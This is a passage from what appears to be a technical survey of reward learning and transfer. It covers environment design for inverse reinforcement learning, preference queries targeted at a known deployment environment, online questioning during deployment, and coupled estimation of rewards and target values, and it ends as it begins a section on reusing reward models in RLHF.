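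| Open rooms | Robot's choice | Regret per step if the nursery is worth 0 | Regret per step if it is worth 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, study, nursery | Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study, nursery | Study | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Nursery only | Nursery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot is equally unsure about the nursery in all three layouts, but the second is the only one where the uncertainty affects what it should do and where the expert's choice resolves it. The rule is policy-focused and applies to a set of environments instead of a single one, much as Lindner and colleagues had suggested for future versions of IDRL. If the highest score falls to 0, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set, even if some of its values are still wrong. It may not do so in environments outside the set.

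The learner also has to combine demonstrations from different environments, which in the Bayesian version of the method only requires multiplying probabilities. A candidate reward's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each demonstration, given that reward and the dynamics of the environment where the expert gave it.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL. AIRL learns a reward g and state values h, and only h depends on the dynamics. The extended method therefore trains a separate h, policy and discriminator for each environment, but a single g for all of them. The reward can depend only on the state, since the same action can have different effects in different environments.

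AIRL provides no distribution over rewards, so the learner builds a substitute. It runs ordinary AIRL separately on each environment's demonstrations and treats the resulting rewards as equally likely. It then picks the environment in which the pooled estimate loses most according to those rewards. This is a crude stand-in for uncertainty, because each of those rewards is as ambiguous as any reward learned from a single environment.

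### Results on changed dynamics

The clearest example is a small maze with three goal cells worth 1 and several lava cells worth −1, where the learner could move the obstacles. The Bayesian version located all three goals and most of the lava after choosing three mazes and seeing two demonstrations in each. In a fixed maze, the expert went to the nearest goal every time, so its demonstrations revealed nothing about the other two. Placing the obstacles at random helped little, because the expert often ended up at the same goal.

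Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested the AIRL version in a larger maze with continuous movement and in MuJoCo tasks with altered gravity and body shapes. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and ten different ones for testing. Every method received 50 demonstrations, which the multi-environment methods spread over five environments, or ten in the maze. For each learned reward, they trained a new policy from scratch in every test environment, so a reward scored well only if it could train a good policy under changed dynamics. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

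| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Pooled AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, using several environments helped, but picking them at random worked at least as well as choosing them deliberately. In the maze, ten chosen environments gave clearly better results than one, while ten random environments did not. AIRL did not improve significantly with more demonstrations in the same maze, whereas the method that kept choosing new mazes improved up to about 25 demonstrations.

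A learned reward does not always transfer better than a copied policy. In Swimmer, both copied policies scored above the expert level, and all the learned rewards did much worse. The old way of swimming evidently still worked after the changes to gravity and body shape.

The researchers also tested the Bayesian version on random environments with 50 states, using one demonstration in each of ten rounds. It had lower regret than choosing environments at random or always using a fixed one. Its regret was still slightly lower than the fixed environment's when the reward was tested in that same environment. These results are averages over only five random problems.

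Choosing environments this way takes a lot of computation. To score an environment, the AIRL version must train a policy for every reward on its list, and the list grows by one each round. A five-round run took half a day to a full day on one machine, even though the learner scored only five candidate environments at a time.

### Comparisons in imagined environments

A person who compares two trajectories doesn't have to act in the environment, so nobody has to build it. *CRED* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) therefore uses hypothetical environments in its preference queries for delivery robots. If all the sensible routes in a neighbourhood cross grass, no comparison of those routes shows how much the customer minds grass. The learner can instead show the customer two routes on an altered map where one is paved.

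CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and type of terrain, and keeps a distribution over the weights. For a given environment, it samples several dissimilar sets of weights and computes the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to reveal most about the weights. An outer search repeats this in different environments and keeps the most informative pair it finds. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next environment using a statistical model fitted to those already tried.

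The rule focuses on reward accuracy because any reduction in uncertainty about the weights counts, even if it would not change a route. This suits a robot that has to work on maps that aren't specified in advance, and it adds few questions when there are only a handful of weights.

In the first version of the paper, Tung and colleagues tested transfer directly. They learned rewards for ten simulated users on one 15-by-15 map, or on altered versions of it, and planned routes on three other maps. With CRED, the routes fell short of the best possible reward by 0.7% on average, compared with 4.4% for the best rival. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 13.5 percentage points respectively. Neither half of the method achieved much alone. The shortfall was 4.5% without altered environments and 4.8% without trajectories for different sampled weights. A well-chosen environment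 is of little use if the two trajectories shown in it don't bring out the difference in preferences. On a real street map, adding environment design to a weaker way of generating trajectories increased the shortfall from 0.6% to 3.5%.

In the later version of *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues describe their method as adapting Kleine Buening and colleagues' idea to comparisons. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards over many combinations of features. With their method, it reached 0.998 in a simulated moon landing, 0.979 for a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for street navigation. A rival method that used only one environment levelled off at about 0.6. Picking environments at random generally did worse than searching for them, although one method that combined random environments with random routes was competitive in the navigation task.

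The later paper also includes a study with 25 people, who answered six queries per task. For the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, but the difference was not statistically significant. For navigation, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, and the difference was significant. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to answer. But Tung and colleagues had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tests whether the method recovers an assigned preference, not whether people judge imagined scenes by the same standards as real ones.

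### Curvature as a measure of information

Neither method comes with a bound on how many questions it takes to learn a reward that transfers. Villin and colleagues, who include two authors of the earlier paper on environment design, provide such a bound for demonstrations. They start from a fixed, finite set of dynamics and aim for a reward whose largest regret over the set is as small as possible:

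minimise over θ the largest value, over all P in the set, of regret(θ, P).

Here P is one of the available dynamics, and the reward is a sum of known features weighted by θ. Giving each state-action pair its own reward is a special case. The regret is that of the policy optimal for θ under P. The returns include a bonus for varied choices because the method assumes the same kind of erratic expert as AIRL does.

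To measure what a demonstration reveals, the method uses the curvature of the best achievable return as a function of θ. The simplest case is an expert who chooses once between two rooms. If the kitchen is worth x more than the study, the expert picks it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The second derivative of the best return with respect to x is then

p(1 − p).

When the rooms are equally good, this is 0.25. When the expert picks the kitchen 99% of the time, it is about 0.01, and estimating x to the same precision takes about 25 times as many demonstrations. Such consistent choices show that the kitchen is much better but reveal little about how much better.

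The same curvature also determines how harmful an error is. If the estimate of x is off by a small amount u, the regret is about ½p(1 − p)u², which is 0.005 for two equally good rooms and an error of 0.2. An expert's choices in an environment are therefore most informative about the reward differences that matter there. The difficulty is covering the differences that matter in all the other environments.

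This regret grows with the square of the error, so it is much smaller than the bounds that grow in proportion to the error, but this applies only to an agent that also varies its choices. If the study is better by 0.1 but the estimate favours the kitchen by 0.1, an agent that always picks the room with the higher estimate loses 0.1 every time.

With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, H_P. The quantity v · H_P v measures how strongly the optimal policy under P responds to a change v in the weights. If it is zero, no amount of data from P can reveal whether the reward differs by v. This happens for potential shaping and for rewards in places the agent cannot reach, like the locked nursery. The remaining directions form the *identifiable subspace* of P. Combining these subspaces for all available dynamics gives the joint identifiable subspace U, which contains everything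 about the reward that demonstrations under those dynamics can determine.

### Choosing by information gain

After each round, the learner fits θ by making the observed trajectories look as close to optimal as possible in all the environments where they occurred. It ignores directions that an environment cannot identify, so that chance variation in the demonstrations does not push the estimate along them. Let H_k be the sum of the curvature matrices of the environments chosen in the first k rounds, and θ* the true weights. Villin and colleagues prove that, once enough data has accumulated, the estimate θ_k satisfies

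(θ_k − θ*) · H_k(θ_k − θ*) ≤ β_k²

with high probability. The possible true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions about which the demonstrations have revealed much and wide in the others. The radius β_k shrinks as the number of demonstrations per round grows, and it depends only weakly on the number of rounds.

The information gain of an environment P compares what matters there with what the learner already knows:

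g_k(P) = the largest value of (v · H_P v)/(v · H_k v) over all directions v in U.

A large gain means that some difference in reward matters for decisions under P but has hardly affected the expert's choices so far. The regret under P is at most g_k(P)β_k², so the bound is largest in the environment with the largest gain, and the active rule queries the expert there next.

For example, a house has ten possible layouts. In nine of them, the expert chooses between the kitchen and the study, and in the tenth, between the study and the nursery. The information gain of a layout here is 1 divided by the number of times the expert has already faced that pair of rooms. Cycling through the layouts for 100 demonstrations gives 90 for the first pair and ten for the second, so the largest gain is 1/10. The active rule gives each pair 50 demonstrations, so the largest gain is 1/50 and the bound on the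 worst regret is one fifth as large.

The curvature depends on the unknown θ*, so the learner has to calculate it from an estimate of θ*. With an early estimate, the learner can badly misjudge which environments are informative. The full method therefore starts with a round-robin warm-up, taking the available dynamics in turn. It switches to the active rule when the estimate is close enough to θ* for the estimated curvatures to be right within a constant factor.

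If nobody can analyse the data between demonstrations, the learner can choose all the environments in advance by setting its estimate of every weight to zero. This makes the curvatures less accurate, but they still reflect which rooms are open in each layout.

### Two guarantees and a bias that more data cannot remove

The first guarantee covers the environments in the set. Let n be the number of rounds, m the number of demonstrations per round and d the dimension of U. If the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and m is below a certain limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ

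regret(θ_n, P) ≤ C × d* × d × log(nm) × log(ηd*nm/δ) / (nm)

for every P in the set. C is a constant, and η measures how consistently the expert picks the better action. The factor d* equals d/η when the dynamics are deterministic, and it can be larger when chance adds noise to the trajectories.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but doesn't appear in the bound. For round-robin, the corresponding analysis guarantees only a bound with the number of environments in place of d. The factor of five arises because the house has ten layouts but only two differences between rooms to learn. If every environment reveals something different, choosing among them brings little improvement over round-robin.

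The limit on m is ηd*T², where T is the number of steps in a demonstration. With deterministic dynamics, ten steps and 20 identifiable dimensions, the limit is 2,000. So when rearranging the room is laborious, someone can collect many demonstrations before each change without weakening the bound for a given total number of demonstrations.

The second guarantee covers dynamics outside the set. Write B for the largest possible size of the weights and g⊥(P) for how strongly the optimal policy under P responds to changes outside U. Then

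regret(θ_n, P) = Õ(d*d/(nm)) + O(g⊥(P)B²),

where Õ hides logarithms. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is a bias that stays the same however many demonstrations the expert gives in the available environments, and no rule for choosing among them can reduce it.

New dynamics do not necessarily cause bias. In the house, the expert never chooses between the kitchen and the nursery, but the learner can estimate how much their values differ by adding its estimates of the kitchen-study and study-nursery differences. If a new layout opens a garage that was locked in all ten earlier layouts, the learner cannot identify the garage's value, just as it could not identify the nursery's when the nursery was locked.

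The short form of the second guarantee also omits some factors that depend on P. In the full version, one of these factors multiplies both terms, and it can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards as the new dynamics depend more on directions outside U. The bound is then very loose for dynamics that differ strongly from those in the set.

A designer can check for the bias before the first demonstration. The identifiable subspace depends on the dynamics but not on the reward, so a designer who knows the dynamics of a planned deployment can compute whether the deployment's subspace lies inside U. If it doesn't, the set needs another environment.

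The warm-up is the weak point of both guarantees. Dividing the information the theorem requires by the most that one demonstration can supply gives a minimum of about 80(T + 1)²d demonstrations, times a logarithm. Even for a one-step task with a single unknown, that is more than 1,800 demonstrations. The proof therefore does not cover a learner limited to 100 demonstrations, as in the experiments. It explains why the active rule is sensible, but evidence that the rule works with so little data has to come from the experiments.

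### Ten environments, then a thousand unseen ones

Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten dynamics, each with 20 states and five actions, and collected 100 demonstrations one at a time. They ran the active rule both from the start and after a warm-up that took a third of the budget. Both versions used a variant of the information gain that sums the contributions from all directions instead of taking only the largest. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

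When all ten dynamics revealed the same information about the reward, choosing among them had no benefit, and copying the expert did about as well as learning a reward. As the dynamics became more diverse, methods that learned from a single environment levelled off at a higher regret. The active rule helped most in "arbitrarily diverse" sets, where some dynamics resembled each other and others did not. In these sets, it favoured dynamics whose rewards transferred well to the rest of the set, and the one most unlike the others. In "uniformly diverse" sets, where every pair differed about equally, it behaved almost like round-robin.

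The researchers then tested each result on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the largest regret, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design by expected regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
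| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the active rule reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with round-robin and by nearly a quarter compared with Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule. On the uniformly diverse sets, it reduced the worst regret by only 9% compared with round-robin, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule did slightly worse than round-robin. Having several environments mattered far more on these sets than choosing well among them.

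Skipping the warm-up gave the best results in both columns, although the proof depends on the warm-up. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may naturally begin with dynamics that reveal directions not yet covered, which is much of the warm-up's purpose.

The last two rows count against the usual argument for learning rewards. On unseen dynamics, repeating the expert's actions had a lower worst regret than optimising a reward learned in the same single environment. A likely reason is that such a reward leaves many differences undetermined, and an agent optimising it under new dynamics may pursue whatever values the estimate assigns them, whereas a copied policy doesn't use an estimate. This fits Lazzati and Metelli's conclusion that repeating the expert's actions is a reasonable compromise when the data cannot separate the remaining explanations. Demonstrations from several environments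 leave fewer explanations to separate, and on the uniformly diverse sets the best learned reward had less than a fifth of the cloned policy's regret.

### What an unsolvable maze reveals

A second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. The expert had to reach one of three goals, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, and wait there. Some mazes were nearly empty, and in others the walls cut off the goals. With 20 demonstrations, the active rule without warm-up reached the worst-case regret that round-robin reached with 100, one per maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

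The active rule often selected mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had said that such mazes yield no information, and cited their rule's tendency to avoid them as an advantage. If no policy can reach anything of value, no policy has any regret, so the maze gets a score near 0.

An expert who wanders evenly through an open maze with no reachable goal reveals that no ordinary cell is better than another. This information doesn't help the agent in that maze, but it helps in solvable mazes, where mistakenly assigning a high reward to an ordinary cell could distract the agent from the goals. A regret-based rule selects the environment where acting on the current reward estimate loses the most reward, while the information-gain rule selects the one whose demonstrations would provide the most new information. The two rules often select the same environment,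 but the mazes show how they can differ. An environment where the agent cannot move, like one that Kleine Buening and colleagues included in their tests, is uninformative by either standard.

The information-gain rule also needs less computation. It reuses the policies the learner already computed to fit the reward, while the older rule has to compute a new policy for every combination of candidate environment and earlier reward estimate. With 100 mazes, that means roughly 2,000 new policies in the twentieth round.

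All of this evidence comes from small problems with at most 49 states, in which the learner knew the dynamics exactly and could compute optimal policies without approximation. The rewards were linear in known features. Villin and colleagues propose using the last layer of a neural network as the features in larger problems, but they have not tested this. Even in small problems, the learner needs a separate optimal policy for every environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many environments.

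The experts were simulated too, and they behaved exactly as the learner assumed. This matters most for the unsolvable mazes, where the inference depends on the expert favouring no direction when there is nothing to gain. A person might instead stand still, retrace a familiar route or keep pushing at the wall nearest the goal. The learner would then mistake a habit for a preference, in a maze it had chosen because it expected the behaviour there to be especially informative.

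## Choosing questions and estimates for a known target environment

Villin and colleagues' learner prepares for every environment in a set because any of them might matter. However, a designer often knows the target environment in advance. For example, a lab may plan to use a learned reward on one particular robot arm, or a family may know which house it is moving to.

Suppose the household robot's present house has four rooms. Tidying is worth 1 per step in the kitchen and 0.6 in the study, and the robot knows both values. The nursery is worth 0 or 0.9, and the garage 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, with each room's possible values equally likely. The family is about to move, and in the new house the robot will look after only a study and a nursery. It can ask for exact ratings before the move but not afterwards.

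A policy-focused learner that considers only the present house asks nothing, because the kitchen is the best room whatever the nursery and garage are worth. An accuracy-focused learner asks about the garage first, because the garage has four possible values and the nursery has only two. But the robot will never tidy the garage again after the move, and only the nursery's value affects what it should do then. If there is time for just one question, the accuracy-focused learner will not find out what the nursery is worth.

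### Raising agreement about the target

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a rule for choosing queries. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two rewards, with parameters w and w′, agree in whatever respects will matter later. Ideally, the learner would ask the questions that bring its plausible rewards into the closest agreement with the true reward. It doesn't know the true reward, so it draws a second plausible reward to stand in for it. The score of a query Q is

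score(Q) = the sum over answers q of P(q) × E[f(w, w′) | q],

where w and w′ are two independent draws from the learner's distribution as it would be after answer q. The learner asks the query with the highest score, updates its distribution and repeats the process.

For the family's move, let f be 1 if two rewards favour the same room in the new house and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn rewards agree half the time. After a question about the garage, they still agree half the time, so that question scores 0.5. After a question about the nursery, they always agree, so that question scores 1, and no further question can raise the score.

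Drawing new rewards for every possible answer to every possible question would take too long. Ellis and colleagues avoid this with Bayes' rule, which gives

P(q) × E[f(w, w′) | q] = E[P(q|w) P(q|w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q).

The average on the right uses the learner's current distribution, so one set of samples from it is enough to score all the queries. Each pair of rewards counts in proportion to how well both predict the answer.

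This method needs only a sample of trajectories from the target on which to measure agreement, whereas IDRL and the maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues have to compute an optimal policy for each candidate reward. It can therefore be used when nobody can yet plan well in the target, but the sample has to be representative. A sample from a robot arm moving at random, for example, might contain none of the movements that a good policy would make.

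The second draw is an imperfect substitute for the true reward. Ellis and colleagues assume that some candidate predicts the person's answers about as well as the true reward does. If none does, the candidates can come to agree on the wrong choice, and the learner will stop asking. The learner also plans only one question ahead. A general theorem guarantees this approach at least 63% of the best possible improvement if extra answers never reduce agreement on average and have diminishing returns, but the paper doesn't show that its measures of agreement meet these conditions.

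Information gain, the accuracy-focused rule, is the special case where f is the log probability that the learner will assign to w after the answer. This f depends on how certain the learner is about the parameters, not on what they do in the target environment, so a parameter that affects only a few trajectories can count as much as one that affects them all.

### Three measures of agreement

Two of the measures that Ellis and colleagues tested use target trajectories directly. The first is based on log-likelihood. The learner takes a set of pairs of target trajectories, which it never shows to anyone, and works out which trajectory in each pair w′ favours. It then adds up the log probabilities that a person with reward w would make the same choices:

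g(w, w′) = the sum over pairs of log P(the choice favoured by w′ | w),

f(w, w′) = g(w, w′) + g(w′, w).

If a person errs in the usual way, a pair contributes −0.13 to g when the return under w is 2 units higher for the trajectory the person chose than for the other one, and −2.13 when it is 2 units lower.

The second measure, the ρ-projection, converts the returns of N target trajectories into shares that add up to 1. The share of trajectory i is

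ρᵢ(w) = exp(return of i under w) / the sum over all j of exp(return of j under w).

Agreement is then the negative of the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares. If three trajectories have returns of 5, 1 and 0, the best has a share of almost 98%. Swapping the returns of the other two moves the list by only 0.016, while swapping the returns of the best two moves it by 1.35.

Log-likelihood also counts pairs of poor trajectories, so it suits someone who wants to compare arbitrary behaviour in the target environment. The ρ-projection mostly reflects disagreement about which trajectories are best, so it is a closer fit when the aim is to find a good policy there.

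The third measure is the negative of the EPIC distance, which compares reward functions while ignoring differences due to potential shaping and positive rescaling. It requires data on individual steps, so Ellis and colleagues used it in only one of their experiments.

### A changed distribution, a different arm and another forum

In all three experiments, the competing rule for choosing questions was information gain on the reward parameters. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes this rule as balancing how much a correct answer would reveal against how confidently the person can give it. In the experiments, a program answered the questions, and about 95% of its answers matched the true reward.

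The first experiment used artificial trajectories, each described by 15 features. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, and Ellis and colleagues drew 50 random sets of true weights. All the features followed a standard normal distribution in the source, but ten of them took values very close to −1 or 1 in the target, while the other five were unchanged. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions of the new rule both clearly beat information gain on the two measures of agreement in the target, and each version did best on the measure it was designed to improve.

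The second experiment simulated a robot arm feeding a patient. Ellis and colleagues collected preferences on a Sawyer arm but wanted a reward for a Jaco arm, which moves differently. The reward was the negative distance between the end of the arm and a goal position for the spoon, and the learner had to infer that position from comparisons of Sawyer trajectories. They sampled 20 goal positions and ran the experiment with 100 random seeds. All three versions of their rule beat information gain on all three measures. This reward was not linear in its parameters, so the rule's advantage is not limited to rewards that are weighted sums.

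The third experiment used Reddit comments. The learner asked about comments from r/askvet, and Ellis and colleagues tested the reward on r/askphilosophy, because most people find it easier to judge an answer about a sick pet than one about philosophy. The learner could compare only comments on the same post. Programs scored each comment on 11 features, including sentiment, several readability formulas and relevance to the original post. Both versions of the new rule again beat information gain. The log-likelihood version eventually did better than the ρ-projection version even on the ρ-projection measure, after being behind earlier. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the rule looks only one question ahead.

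The comments were real, but the "true" preferences about good writing were 50 random sets of weights, each applied unchanged to both forums. Real readers may want different things from a philosopher than from a vet. If so, preferences collected in one forum would give the wrong reward for the other, however well the learner chose its questions.

Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain, a method that tries to reduce uncertainty about all parameters equally. These results show that a planned transfer is not by itself a reason to choose queries that improve overall reward accuracy. When designers can sample trajectories from the target environment, they can choose questions that target the errors that will matter there.

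It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the target. In the first experiment, the ten altered features kept the same mean and almost the same variance, so none became unimportant in the target. Part of the advantage may come from measuring agreement about behaviour instead of parameters, which could help even without a change of environment. Running the same rule with agreement measured on source trajectories would separate the two effects, but Ellis and colleagues did not make that comparison. They also did not train policies on the learned rewards, so the results concern agreement in the target rather than regret. The method has so far worked with rewards that have at most about 15 unknown parameters, and the researchers leave large neural networks to future work.

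### Asking after the robot has arrived

Questions for the target environment don't need to be planned in advance if someone there can answer them during deployment. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) introduces a method that asks only when the answer is worth the interruption.

Before deployment, the robot learns to perform a whole family of tasks, each with its own reward. For every task ω, it learns Q(s, a; ω), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting well. Once deployed, it doesn't know which task its user has in mind, so it keeps a probability distribution over ω. At each step it considers asking the user to choose between two actions, and calculates what the answer would be worth:

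value of the question = E over answers of [max over a of E[Q(s, a; ω) | answer]] − max over a of E[Q(s, a; ω)].

If the most valuable question exceeds a threshold c, the robot asks it and updates its distribution. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest average value. (Myers and colleagues' printed formula takes the maximum before the average, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The formula above follows their description in words.)

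Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slower one, and its passenger is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. Overtaking is worth 1 to a hurried passenger and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 0.6 to both. Without asking, the car does best by slowing down, with an expected value of 0.6. With a reliable answer, it can overtake for a hurried passenger and slow down for a cautious one, which raises the expected value to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. The question is therefore worth 0.2. On an empty road, where both kinds of passenger want the same thing, the question is worth nothing, even though the passenger's type is just as uncertain.

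In a simulated highway task, Myers and colleagues gave the car policies for 100 sets of driving preferences and tested it on other sets, with a program answering its questions. They also ran a study in which 22 people each stated a preferred lane and speed, then answered the car's questions during five drives with each method, without knowing which method was in use. They compared their method with one that asked questions at random moments and another that asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

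| Method | Questions | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane | "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the question | 8.24 | 0.00 | 7.9% | 56% | 5.32 |
| Uncertainty | 10.33 | 8.51 | 14.7% | 51% | 4.00 |
| Random | 8.81 | 1.03 | 11.3% | 47% | 4.23 |

Under the uncertainty rule, the car wasted most of its questions by repeating them at consecutive steps. The car can remain uncertain about an action's value after an answer, so a rule based only on this uncertainty will make it ask again, even when another answer would change nothing. In simulated gridworlds, the uncertainty rule did worse than random questions. In the user study, participants rated the new method significantly higher than random questions on all five survey items. The new method differed significantly from the uncertainty rule only in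 the last column of the table, and the differences in lane keeping are small relative to their standard errors.

Myers and colleagues also tested the method on a Fetch robot arm, which had to push a cup to a goal location it was not given. The arm used policies trained in simulation, and a program again simulated the user. The arm could reach the goal from starting positions where the method had succeeded in simulation.

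This is a working example of asking before acting, which the robot with the pear needed to do. But the user study introduced new preferences while keeping the dynamics the same, so it does not test whether the method would detect an opened wall.

Asking later in this way also requires the robot to already have policies for a family of tasks. If none of those tasks is close to what the user wants, the answers can only lead the robot to the nearest task it knows. The method assumes that people can answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic. People may also struggle to compare two raw movements of a robot arm without a visualisation. The calculation treats each question as the last one on the current drive, so it can undervalue a question whose answer is useful only when combined with later ones.

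### Estimating the reward together with the target's values

A learner that can't ask more questions can still use what it knows about the target when it infers a reward from its data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of doing this. The learner has expert demonstrations from the source environment and records of actions and their outcomes in the target. The target records contain no rewards, and the actions in them need not come from an expert. The two environments share a reward, but the dynamics, the discount factor and the size of the bonus for varied choices may differ.

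In the usual *modular* approach, the learner estimates the reward from the source data, then holds it fixed while calculating the values of actions in the target. In the *coupled* approach, the learner solves the equations for the source reward and the target values together. Both approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, so coupling doesn't address the identifiability problem. The learner still has to select one reward by fixing its average under an anchor policy, and a wrong anchor leads to the same mistake in both approaches. They differ in how errors from limited data affect the target values.

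To see how, suppose the target reward depends on a single number x, which the source data determine through the equation

x = 0.1 + 0.9x.

The correct solution is x = 1, but the fitting procedure stops at 0.8. The modular route puts 0.8 into the target reward, along with its error of 0.2. The learner already has enough information to correct this error. At x = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.82, so the two sides differ by 0.02, and dividing this difference by 1 − 0.9 gives the full error of 0.2. The coupled route makes a correction of this kind automatically, because the source estimate can still change while the learner solves for the target values.

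With many unknowns and nonlinear equations, the correction is no longer exact, but it removes the *first-order* effect of the mismatch, which is the part of the error in the target that is proportional to the mismatch. The remaining error shrinks faster than the mismatch does. For example, if the remaining error is proportional to the square of the mismatch, halving the mismatch reduces that error to a quarter.

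Coupling removes only this error. Suppose the source records contain too few transitions, so the learner estimates a factor of 0.88 instead of 0.9. The solution is then 0.83, and solving the equation more accurately does not bring it closer to 1. Errors in the estimated source and target dynamics affect both routes. So does an error in the estimate of how often the expert chooses each action, unless the learner adds a further correction derived in the paper. If the modular route solved its source equations exactly, coupling would have no mismatch to correct. Coupling therefore helps most when the source fit is poor. The researchers caution that the coupled route is not guaranteed to do better on every finite dataset, because it has to solve a larger problem.

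### What the data must cover

The error bound for the coupled route depends on coverage in both environments:

- the target data must cover the states and actions that the best target policy visits;
- the source data must cover those that the anchor policy would visit in the source;
- the source data must also cover those that the best target policy visits in the target;
- the expert must take the anchor policy's actions often enough for the learner to compare other actions with them.

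The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. The source expert has no reason to visit the states that the target's best policy will visit. If the anchor action is "no treatment" and doctors always treat the sickest patients, the demonstrations never include the anchor action in the states where the choice matters most.

The bound for the modular route also requires the target data to cover the policies that arise as the target values shift from their true level to the level implied by the estimated reward. As in Metelli and colleagues' analysis, the learned reward's errors affect where data are needed. The bound for the coupled route does not need this condition.

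Even with good coverage, these guarantees improve slowly. The bound on the squared error in the target values shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, and the bound on regret is proportional to the error itself. Halving the regret bound therefore takes about 16 times as much data from both environments.

### Better values for simulated sepsis patients

The researchers tested both routes in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states. At each of 20 steps, a doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), for eight possible actions. The anchor was no treatment. The target patients responded slightly differently from the source patients. The probabilities of what happened next differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and at most 2.6, in total variation, a standard measure of the difference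 between two distributions. Every outcome that was impossible in the source was also impossible in the target.

The learner had 25,000 target episodes and between 2,500 and 12,500 source episodes. The coupled route helped most when source data were scarce. A third method, Coupled-Offset, started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction. The table shows the results with 2,500 source episodes and the smallest bonus for varied choices, averaged over ten datasets with ten runs each. All columns except regret are mean squared errors.

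| Method | Regret in the target | Target action values | Target state values | Reward in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.74 | 4.76 |
| Coupled-Offset | 0.168 | 3.26 | 6.42 | 18.6 |

Coupling reduced the error in the state values by 92%, but it reduced regret by less than 2%. With larger bonuses for variety, coupling reduced regret by about 4% and 1%. The effects differed because almost all of the error in the state values came from misjudging the values of the actions that the learned policy chose. Only about 0.016 came from differences between the learned policy and the best one. The modular estimate apparently got the level of the values badly wrong but mostly kept the actions in the right order. Such an error has little effect on the choice of treatment, but it matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to predict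 how well a patient will do.

These numbers come from favourable conditions. The learner received the expert's exact action probabilities, so it used the source episodes only to estimate how patients' conditions change. The researchers also defined the true reward using the same anchor as the learner. The experiment therefore measures how estimation errors carry over from source to target, but not the regret that a wrong anchor could cause.

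The last column shows that Coupled-Offset's source reward had more than three times the error of the modular one, yet its target values were much better and its regret was slightly lower. The researchers trace most of the extra reward error to poor estimates for the no-treatment action. Each recovered reward is a comparison with that action, so an error there affects the rewards of all the other actions in the same state. Someone who chose between these two methods by the accuracy of their source rewards would have picked the one that did worse in the target. The fully coupled method had a more accurate source reward than the modular one and also did better in the target, so a good target result does not require an inaccurate reward.

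A reward estimated as a separate module can thus work less well for a particular target than one estimated for that target. The modular approach still has practical advantages, because one team can estimate the reward before anybody has target data, and others can then use it in several environments. The coupled approach has to wait for target data, and its guarantee applies only to the target it was solved for. Passing Coupled-Offset's reward on to a third hospital would be risky, because its errors about untreated patients might affect the choice of treatment there. A team that expects new targets could save the demonstrations and source records along with the reward, so that whoever runs the next environment can re-estimate the reward with that environment's data.

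## Reusing reward models to train other language models

With language models, people often reuse the fitted reward model itself. Some developers publish their reward models, and others download them to train language models that may not have existed when the annotators made their comparisons.

The prompt x is the start state, the answer y is the trajectory, and the language model is the policy. A reward model is usually a second language model, modified to read a prompt and an answer and output one number, r(x, y). It is trained on comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, under the assumption that people choose by the same formula as in McKinney and colleagues' relearning experiments. If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the formula predicts that a person picks it 88% of the time. The comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, since adding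 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of these probabilities, but this does no harm because a language model can't choose its prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π_ref),

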